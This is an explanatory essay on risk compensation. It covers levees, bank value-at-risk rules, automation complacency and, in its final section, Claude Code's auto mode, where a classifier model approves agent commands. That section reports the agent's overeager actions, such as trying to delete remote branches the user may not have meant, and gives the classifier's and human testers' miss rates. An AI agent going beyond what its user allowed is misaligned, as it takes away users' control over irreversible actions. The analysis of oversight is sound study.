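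Anderson and colleagues found that deaths inside cars were still about 8% lower four or more years after a strict seat belt law took effect. Wilde could reply that the laws had also made people less willing to accept risk, but the theory gives no way to check this. Vrolix reports critics' complaint that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target level of risk or how to measure it. Without a separate measure of the target, a lasting fall in accidents can always be explained as a fall in the target. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, similarly complain that modelling in this field has produced few testable hypotheses.

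It is possible to reject Wilde's theory and still accept that compensation occurs. Most researchers agree that road users adapt to some safety measures, and people behave similarly outside traffic. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stand nearer to someone in a mask, but that this offsets at most part of the mask's protection.

### When people compensate

In a 2000 review, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund gave four conditions that make risk compensation more likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they gain something by changing their behaviour, and they are free to change it.

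These conditions account for much of the variation on the road. A driver can't see or feel an energy-absorbing steering column, but a taxi driver feels antilock brakes at every hard stop. A racing driver who takes more risks may win the race, while a commuter who does the same saves a few minutes and may get a speeding ticket. Companies publish safety verdicts about AI so that customers will notice them, and a customer who stops reading every action an agent takes can save hours. Whether the customer can do that depends partly on which settings the company lets people change.

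### A model of the choice

A simple economic model shows why it matters so much how far fear had been holding people back. Its running example is an AI company, but the mathematics applies to anyone using something dangerous.

The user chooses C, which is how intensively to use the system. S measures how safe the system is, and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S). A disaster is worth 0 to the user. Otherwise the user gets C + k, where k is the value of going without the system altogether. The user therefore chooses C to maximise

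e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more use raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of receiving it at a proportional rate of 1/S. The user does best when these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is below k, the user does best by not using the system.

Suppose k is 1 and S is 2. The user chooses C = 1, and the chance of disaster is 39%. Engineers then double S to 4. If use stayed the same, the chance of disaster would fall to 22%. But the user now chooses C = 3, which raises the chance to 53%, so the offset share is 178%. Like the organisation that automated more when its system failed less often, the user is still better off, because the expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

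The value of k matters because it is what the user risks losing. If k were 0, going without the system would be as bad as the disaster. Use would then double whenever safety doubled, so the chance of disaster would stay at 63%.

All this assumes that more use always brings more benefit, which is rarely true. In the table, k is still 1 and S again doubles from 2 to 4, but use brings no further benefit beyond a certain level. In every row the user starts at C = 1, with a 39% chance of disaster.

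| Level beyond which more use brings no benefit | Use after the improvement | Chance of disaster after the improvement | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 31% | 53% |
| 2 | 2 | 39% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 3 | 53% | 178% |

When the limit is 1, the user was already doing everything worth doing, so the whole safety gain remains. When the limit is 3 or more, fear of disaster had kept use to a third or less of what the user would otherwise have chosen, and the improvement lets use increase.

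Aviation has probably been through both situations. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made mass air travel possible and so increased the number of crashes. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, and further improvements made each flight much safer. This may also explain why compensation seems stronger in racing, where going slightly faster can decide the result, than in ordinary driving.

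People respond to how safe they think something is, which may differ from how safe it is. Suppose there is no limit on useful use, and S rises only from 2 to 3 but the user thinks it has risen to 4. The user then chooses C = 3 and faces a 63% chance of disaster. A user who knew the true value of S would have chosen C = 2 and faced a 49% chance. An exaggerated safety verdict could do harm in this way even if the system had improved.

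The exact figures depend on the formula for the chance of disaster, which the author chose for simplicity. Some safeguards make modest use much safer and reckless use only slightly safer. The author recommends these safeguards because they give people less reason to increase use.

The author does not claim to know how strong risk compensation is for AI. One possible example is training models with human feedback to make them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. The author guessed that safety fears were not yet holding companies back much, which would make compensation weak, and that it would become stronger if AI came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks. AI has become far more capable since then, so the first part of that guess may be out of date.

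### How large the effect usually is

For most road safety measures, compensation is probably partial. It seems to be close to zero for seat belts and to cancel perhaps a fifth to a third of the safety gain in stock-car racing. The Munich taxis and early Formula One are the best evidence that people sometimes use up the whole gain. There is little evidence that compensation more than cancels the gain, and much of it comes from seat-belt studies that did not account for people being more likely to buckle up on dangerous roads. Short studies may miss responses that take many years, though, such as building houses behind a new levee.

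Drivers can also increase their exposure only so much in response to safer cars. A 10% improvement in safety has a break-even factor of only 1.11, but the NASCAR drivers' exposure rose by a factor of about 1.02, well below it. Drivers don't travel five times as far because a car has better brakes, but the use of an AI agent can grow that much. Small offsets among drivers are therefore weak evidence that the offset will be small for AI.

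## Accredited levees and approved bank risk models

A levee can increase exposure far more than better brakes can, because it may turn farmland into a suburb. The geographer Gilbert White raised this problem before finishing the dissertation *Human Adjustment to Floods* in 1942. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many American levees, credits White with showing that flood defences sometimes fail, and that they can increase the damage when people develop the land behind them, believing it is safe. Researchers call this the *levee effect*, and it can start before the levee is finished. *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, an account in *Resources* of later reports by White and associates, describes over-optimistic developers moving onto floodplains as soon as engineering work begins.

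The US government also decides whether to accredit levees, and its decision changes what the people living behind them must do and pay. Bank regulators did something similar when they approved banks' own models of risk.

### What accreditation changes

FEMA (2020), the federal emergency agency, accredits a levee if it is high and strong enough to hold back a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, and if its owner operates and maintains it properly. A flood that severe has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

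Owners of property in a high-risk flood zone must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. When FEMA accredits a levee, it redraws the flood map, and the requirement no longer applies behind the levee. FEMA's *Be an Informed Resource* still recommends insurance there, because the hazard is "just reduced, not removed". Stanford Woods Institute's *Levee accreditation and its links to insurance costs in California* (2026) points out that accreditation is a mapping and insurance designation and doesn't guarantee public safety. But the requirement to insure ends all at once when a levee meets the standard, almost as if accreditation did guarantee safety.

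Vinnakota (2024), in *Essays in the Economics of Natural Disasters*, studied how levees affect flood insurance by comparing places whose levees were built or accredited in different years. After construction, the share of homes with flood insurance fell by 1.6 percentage points from a base of 8%. For 40 levees with both dates on record, Vinnakota could separate the effect of construction from that of accreditation. Construction lowered the insured share by 3.2 points from a base of 5.1%. Accreditation then raised it by 2.4 points, though people might be expected to drop their insurance at that point.

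Accreditation therefore seems to have brought some insurance customers back, probably because it made insurance cheaper. This result is tentative, since both estimates were significant only at the 10% level. Removing the insurance requirement may have mattered little because so many people ignored it. By one estimate that Vinnakota cites, only 48% of households in the high-risk zones had flood insurance in 2019. Longenecker (2019) studied eight cities in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* and came to the opposite conclusion, arguing that accreditation leaves homes more vulnerable by cancelling the insurance requirement.

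### When property grows faster than safety

Suppose a floodplain holds $100 million of property and has a 5% chance each year of a flood that would destroy all of it. A new levee cuts the chance to 1%. FEMA accredits the levee, builders move in, and the floodplain ends up with $800 million of property.

| | Property | Yearly chance of flood | Expected yearly loss | Loss in one flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
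| Before the levee | $100 million | 5% | $5 million | $100 million |
| After the levee, before new building | $100 million | 1% | $1 million | $100 million |
| After new building | $800 million | 1% | $8 million | $800 million |

The levee makes floods five times rarer, so the break-even factor is 5. Exposure grows by a factor of 8, so the offset share is 7/4, or 175%.

FEMA's accreditation is still correct, because the levee holds back the same floods as before. But the accreditation covers only the levee's ability to hold back floods. The expected loss also depends on how many people and how much property the water can reach, just as the harm from an AI agent depends on its permissions.

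The result depends on what would have happened without the levee. If property would have doubled to $200 million anyway, the expected loss without the levee would have been $10 million, and the levee would have cut that to $2 million without the extra building. The extra building cancels $6 million of that $8 million reduction, so the offset share is 75%. The levee still reduces losses by $2 million.

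Residents may not notice the problem for a long time. With a 5% yearly chance of flooding, only about one town in five would go thirty years without a flood. With a 1% chance, about three in four would, so most residents would have no experience of flooding that might make them doubt the official map.

### New Orleans

Congress authorized a large levee project around New Orleans in 1965, after Hurricane Betsy. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argued that federal efforts to make hazardous areas safer had greatly increased the potential for catastrophic losses, which Burby called the *safe development paradox*. Beatley (2009), in *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina*, quotes Burby as saying that protecting existing buildings accounted for only 21% of the benefits needed to justify the project. The other 79% was to come from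 new development that the levees would make possible. The planners had therefore predicted the deployment response and counted it as a benefit.

According to *Katrina's Costly Wake*, by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, most of the buildings in New Orleans East went up after Betsy, and the Corps had extended levees into wetlands there specifically to encourage building. The city's last plan before Hurricane Katrina did not mention flooding. The storm destroyed the district in 2005. Along the whole coast, it killed over 1,800 people and caused more than $200 billion in damage.

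Burby's account explains why so many homes were in danger, but not why the levees failed. Some floodwalls broke before the water reached the height they were designed for. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that several levees had also settled and needed raising to give the intended protection. The levee effect was therefore not to blame for all the damage, and the forty years of housing also had value.

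During the rebuilding, an official standard intended as a minimum also became the target. According to Brookings' *Twenty Years after Hurricane Katrina and the failures of the federal levees*, the old system was supposed to withstand a storm with a 1-in-250 chance of occurring in any year. Congress told the Corps to restore protection quickly to the 1-in-100 level, because the area needed that level to get insurance and loans again. The Corps took this to mean that the authorized level of protection was now lower.

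### How much building levees cause

Georgic and Klaiber (2022) found in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with areas without levee protection. The effect faded but lasted for decades.

That is a large response, but it may be much too small to cancel the safety gain. If a levee raises the growth of housing on a floodplain from 2% to 3% a year, after thirty years there will be about 34% more housing than there would have been without it. If the levee also makes floods five times rarer, the offset share is only about 8%. An eightfold increase in housing is possible where a levee opens up empty land, but it is more than one would expect from Georgic and Klaiber's average.

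In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied thousands of levees using about 70 years of land-use data. After levees were built, urban growth sped up more in the protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties. But the pattern was far from universal, and in some counties growth slowed after a levee was built. The levee effect also weakened over time, perhaps because of regulation.

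Other evidence counts against a general rule that levees backfire. ASFPM's *The US Is Finally Curbing Floodplain Development, Research Shows* reports that since about 2000, developers have built 844,000 homes on American floodplains, fewer than expected given the amount of available land there. This figure covers floodplains in general, so new levees could still attract building locally. A levee can also reduce total losses but leave many of the people it is meant to protect worse off. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of a levee district on the Mississippi where the levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them. The risk rose because water that gets over a levee can do far more harm.

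### Showing the risk that remains

One remedy is to map the *residual risk*, the risk that remains behind a working levee. FEMA's maps can show land behind an accredited levee as a moderate-hazard area, where the agency strongly recommends insurance but does not require it.

FEMA also changed how it prices flood insurance. Since 2021, its Risk Rating 2.0 system has taken more account of residual risk and of each property's features, including how close it is to a levee. Before that, according to the Stanford Woods Institute, California households behind non-accredited levees paid roughly twice as much as they would have if FEMA had accredited the levee. The new system is narrowing that gap, but it doesn't redraw the old maps, and accreditation still affects where insurance is compulsory and where stricter building codes apply. A homeowner's premium can therefore reflect the danger even in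 a zone where the government doesn't require insurance. In a letter, the Office of Congressman Troy Carter complained that policyholders get conflicting information about their risk from the prices and the maps.

It is too early to know whether the new prices have changed where people build. Ding and colleagues' finding that the levee effect weakened is the most encouraging evidence that regulation can work, but many other things changed over those decades, so the study can't show that any particular rule caused the weakening.

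### Value-at-risk

Banks that trade shares, bonds and other assets use *value-at-risk*, or VaR, to estimate how much they could lose. VaR is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 1% level is $50 million, it should lose more than that on about two or three trading days a year. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so a bank that loses $51 million on its worst days can have the same VaR as one that loses $5 billion.

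Banks usually estimate VaR from past price movements. In the late 1990s, regulators began to let banks use their own approved VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed for their trading. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The rules required capital of at least three times the ten-day VaR, and more if a bank's losses exceeded its daily VaR too often. An approved model therefore worked much like a self-updating safety verdict, because the bank could hold more assets when the model's estimate of risk fell.

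Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe how this can undermine the estimate. They use *endogenous risk* for the risk that market participants create by reacting to one another, on top of the risk from outside news. If a bank holds just enough capital to cover its VaR, then

assets / capital = 1 / VaR

where VaR is now the amount at risk per dollar of assets. The left-hand side is the bank's *leverage*. When measured risk falls, permitted leverage rises.

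Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and a VaR of 5 cents per dollar of assets, so it can hold $200 billion of assets. Markets stay calm, VaR falls to 4 cents, and the bank buys another $50 billion. Prices then drop 1%. The bank loses $2.5 billion, leaving $7.5 billion of capital and $247.5 billion of assets. The drop also pushes VaR back up to 5 cents, so the bank may now hold only $150 billion and has to sell $97.5 billion. If it had never expanded, the same drop would have forced it to sell $38 billion.

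A bank selling alone could probably find buyers, but other banks have similar models and hold similar assets, so they all have to sell at once. Their sales lower prices further, which reduces the banks' capital, raises measured risk, and forces more sales. Danielsson and colleagues compare this to the Millennium Bridge in London, where pedestrians steadied themselves against a small sway, fell into step, and made the bridge sway more.

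They then simulated a market with and without banks under a VaR limit, using the same sequence of outside news. With the banks, prices rose further and then crashed harder. Unrelated assets also began to fall together because the same banks were selling them, so spreading money across such assets gives less protection in a crisis.

In the model, everyone correctly forecasts how much prices will fluctuate. The forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it comes true after people react to it. When banks have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and prices fluctuate less than they would from outside news alone. The fluctuations grow only after losses have reduced that capital. A bank could therefore be right about tomorrow's risk every day while the conditions for a crash build up.

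A further weakness of real risk models is that nearly all of them assume the banks' own trading doesn't affect price movements. Like the forecasting equations that Lucas criticized, they can work well until behaviour changes. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be reasonable on 99.9% of trading days but not on the rest, which are the days that matter for a crisis.

Some evidence supports the first half of the loop. In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin found that financial firms' leverage tended to be high when their VaR was low. This doesn't show that regulation was responsible, since a careful bank might follow the same rule without being told to. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* presents a model in which a VaR limit usually amplifies shocks to the economy but can sometimes dampen them.

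### Measured and actual losses in 2007 and 2008

If its risk model had been accurate, the Swiss bank UBS would have had losses above its 1% value at risk (VaR) on two or three days a year. Its annual reports show 29 such days in 2007 and 50 in 2008. In 2007 it lost about $18.7 billion on investments linked to American home loans.

UBS explained part of the failure in a 2008 report to its shareholders. Many of the losses came from "super senior" investments, whose holders would lose money only after other investors in the same pool of loans had lost theirs. These investments had the highest credit rating, so the bank's model estimated their risk from five years of prices for top-rated products. Those prices had barely moved. Even positions that UBS had not hedged hardly raised its VaR, so the limits did little to stop traders from buying more.

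This fits the first half of Danielsson and colleagues' loop, in which calm prices permit larger positions. But the UBS model was also wrong from the start, because a good credit rating and a few quiet years were poor evidence of what would happen if house prices fell nationwide. The number of days on which losses exceeded VaR can't show how much of the loss came from that mistake and how much from banks selling together.

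### Making capital rules less sensitive to calm

In 2009, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, added a *stressed VaR* to the capital requirement. Banks calculate it for the assets they hold now using prices from a year of severe losses, such as 2008, so it doesn't fall just because markets have been quiet.

In the earlier example, a fall in VaR from 5 cents to 4 let the bank hold 25% more assets. Suppose the bank must also hold capital for a stressed VaR of 8 cents. Its total requirement then falls from 13 cents to 12, and it can hold only about 8% more assets. It also starts with $77 billion in assets instead of $200 billion. But stressed VaR still depends on past data, and a new kind of asset may have no bad year on record.

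A *countercyclical buffer* is extra capital that regulators make banks hold while lending is booming and let them use in a downturn. The Basel Committee introduced one in 2010, normally up to 2.5% of a bank's assets after weighting them for risk. Danielsson and colleagues supported rules of this kind, but warned that a buffer is useless if banks can't draw on it. They repeat the economist Charles Goodhart's story of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to leave because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times.

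The first big test came in March 2020, when the Bank of England responded to the pandemic by cutting its buffer from 1% to zero. The United States had never raised its own buffer, so it had nothing to release. Banks kept lending, but it is hard to tell how much the buffers helped, because governments were guaranteeing many of the loans and central banks were supporting markets. A Basel Committee review in 2021 found some signs that banks with little capital to spare lent less than others, which suggests that they were reluctant to use their buffers.

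The old loop also remained. Prices swung so much that many banks' losses exceeded their VaR, which would have raised their capital requirements in the middle of the crisis. The European Central Bank and British regulators granted temporary relief to prevent this. Danielsson and colleagues had warned that better capital rules would not remove other causes of forced selling. Banks use VaR to limit their own traders, and both lenders and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers demand more collateral when prices become unstable.

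## People who stop watching reliable machines

A fall in oversight can be much harder to see than new houses behind a levee or larger positions in a bank's accounts, because the same person may sit at the same screen but pay less attention. *Automation complacency* means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. It lowers c, the share of dangerous attempts that oversight catches, even if nobody decided to reduce oversight.

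### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

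After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine that never changed were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one that kept changing. The changes presumably gave the second group a reason to keep looking.

This comparison doesn't by itself show that people watch a better machine less closely, because the unchanging group also included unreliable routines. Other research supports that conclusion. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites evidence that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. It also lists studies of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

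When participants in a study by Parasuraman and colleagues had nothing to do except watch an automated routine, they caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other work that competes for attention. A company that tests an AI agent with full-time reviewers could easily overestimate how much those reviewers will catch once they have other duties.

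In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also examined *automation bias*, in which people overlook problems that a decision aid fails to flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong. They concluded that it affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. So a company can't assume that experienced reviewers are immune, or that a reminder to stay alert will be enough.

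### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Uber used to put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, it gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the recording simpler. The company told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. The decision raised n and probably lowered c at the same time, as a deployment response can, but it isn't a clear case of a reflexive assessment because a safety verdict didn't cause it.

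Suppose two operators each look away a third of the time, independently. Both look away at the same time a ninth of the time, so removing one operator triples the time when nobody is watching. If the company then uses the same staff to run twice as many cars, total unwatched driving rises sixfold. The real effect could have been smaller, because the second operator also had a laptop to look at, or larger, because the NTSB thought that a second person reminded the driver to do the job.

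The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the operator.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

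The operator had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for nearly a third of the trip. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

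The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation is plausible, but streaming a show was also a deliberate breach of company rules. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and it probably missed others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

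When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor.

### Drivers over the first month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, has measured how drivers' attention changes as they get used to automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo with two driving aids. Adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. Pilot Assist does this and also keeps the car in its lane. Instruments in the cars recorded when drivers handled electronic devices or took both hands off the wheel.

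At first, drivers lost focus about equally often with and without automation, according to *US study shows drivers let their focus slip*, a summary by the European Transport Safety Council. They lost focus more often the longer they used Pilot Assist, and the difference was substantial after a month, so a test lasting only a few days would have missed it.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were less likely to disengage when using adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually. One possible reason is that they still had to steer.

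Ten volunteers is a small sample. A follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, covered 29 people in three groups. In the second half of the month, drivers were again more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but the pattern differed between groups. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time, at about the same rate in the first two weeks as in the last two, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. So attention doesn't always fade gradually, and some drivers may stop paying attention almost as soon as they get the car.

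### Doctors who work with AI

A doctor who works with AI is supposed to notice what it misses, which requires being able to do the job without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether that ability changed among doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

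Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, 2.9 points more than when it was off. A trial that compared only those two groups would have favoured the AI. But 25.3% is below the 28.4% that the doctors had managed before they had any AI, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. If working with AI makes doctors worse at working alone, the unaided results of doctors who use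 it on alternate days understate how well doctors would perform if they had never used it.

This was an observational study, and something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggested that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. The patients also differed between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but could not adjust for how tired or rushed the doctors were.

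The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, one of them falling 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. That would happen if their early rates had been high by chance and then returned to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed. Budzyń and colleagues later said their study offered hypotheses for better trials to test.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial showed no lasting decline in how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

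| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might have been temporary. Osmani likewise doubted that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. But the Norwegian trial is weak evidence that experienced doctors keep their skills, because AI didn't help the Norwegian doctors find more polyps and they may never have relied on it much.

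*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

### Lost attention, lost skill and a choice to check less

Reviewers may miss an error because they aren't looking closely enough, or because they have lost the skill to spot it even when they look carefully. Removing competing work may help with lost attention, as it did in the flight simulator, but lost skill needs practice. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

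Other reviewers stay alert and skilled but decide that checking isn't worth the effort. They may well be right, as the AI agents were in the earlier experiment when they checked reliable teammates less. Incentives matter too. In a comment for the UK Science Media Centre, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, suggested that doctors may find it less risky to agree with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend the decision if they are wrong.

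Suppose it takes two minutes to check a machine's output, and a check catches 90% of errors. Each missed error gives the reviewer 100 minutes of extra work. If the machine makes errors in 4% of its outputs, a check saves 3.6 minutes on average (0.04 × 0.9 × 100), so it is worth doing. If a new machine makes errors in only 1% of its outputs, a check saves 0.9 minutes on average but still takes two, so a sensible reviewer stops checking.

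The last column of the table assumes that each missed error also costs other people 200 minutes.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Errors that get through | Reviewer's time | Everyone's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, checked | 4 | 2,400 minutes | 3,200 minutes |
| New machine, checked | 1 | 2,100 minutes | 2,300 minutes |
| New machine, unchecked | 10 | 1,000 minutes | 3,000 minutes |

The reviewer saves 1,100 minutes by not checking the new machine, but everyone together loses 700 minutes. An assessment based on the reviewer continuing to check would have predicted one missed error per 1,000 outputs, but there are ten. The offset share is 300%.

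If errors harmed only the reviewer, giving up the checks would be the right decision for everyone. The assessment's prediction of one missed error would still be wrong, because it assumed that the reviewer would keep checking.

A second reviewer has even less reason to check. With the old machine, the first reviewer leaves only four errors in every 1,000 outputs. Looking for them takes the second reviewer two minutes per output and saves about 0.4 minutes. If the safety assessment was based on two independent checks, the predicted rate was 0.4 missed errors per 1,000 outputs, but the actual rate is 4 because the second reviewer reasonably decides not to check.

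As long as use doesn't grow, a loss of oversight can add only a limited amount of harm. If reviewers caught 90% of errors and then stopped checking entirely, the harm would be ten times as great. So a new machine that makes errors less than a tenth as often as the old one is safer without reviewers than the old one was with them.

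## Claude Code's auto mode: from tested option to default

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default settings of its coding agent, Claude Code, so that an automated check, rather than the user, approves most commands. Its tests suggested that people caught very few dangerous commands. Anthropic made the change in response to a safety verdict, and it published enough figures to calculate how much more people could use the agent before the extra use cancelled out the safety gain.

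### How auto mode works

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, the original default, it asks the user to approve most of these actions. In *auto mode*, a second AI model called a *classifier* decides whether to approve them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post of 25 March 2026, explains which actions the classifier checks. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since programmers can review and undo such edits. The classifier checks most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage checks whether it is and whether the user asked for it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes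 back to asking the user.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to stop mistakes and *overeager* actions, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. A user once asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local branches.

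To test the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions. The fast stage alone missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower stage cut these false alarms to 0.4% and raised the misses to 17%. In effect, Anthropic accepted more misses so that the agent could work with fewer interruptions.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic learned of some of these actions because employees had refused them, so the test can't show whether the classifier does better than an attentive person.

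### From an option to the default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March as an optional preview on its Team plan. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presented it as a safer alternative to a setting that turns off all permission requests, but still recommended using it only in isolated environments. Anthropic's post the next day described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skipped permissions, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully. It added that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

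Over the following months, Anthropic offered auto mode on more plans, and on 10 July it made it available to all Claude Code users. On 7 August it announced that auto mode would become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which cover most individual subscribers and smaller organisations. The change took effect on 14 August, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt to switch.

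Auto mode became the default later for large organisations and for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers. According to Anthropic's current documentation, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan and provider. One exception is organisations that have applied the settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, whose sessions still start in manual mode.

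On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In the same notice, Anthropic said that the published data are specific to Claude Code.

In March, auto mode was mainly for users who had given up on approving commands, but by August it was the default for anyone who had not chosen a setting, including those who read every request. Anthropic also changed its standard of comparison. In August it tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and concluded that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure.

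### How well people check commands

For the main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

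The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. Asking the testers as well would have stopped only six of them, compared with about 16 if the two checks had been independent. The testers probably caught fewer because some commands are hard for anyone to recognize as dangerous. A company that kept both checks and assumed they were independent would slightly overestimate its protection.

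The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like automation complacency, although each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue explains little of the harm, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. The share they missed later was about 95%, a relative increase of only about 14%.

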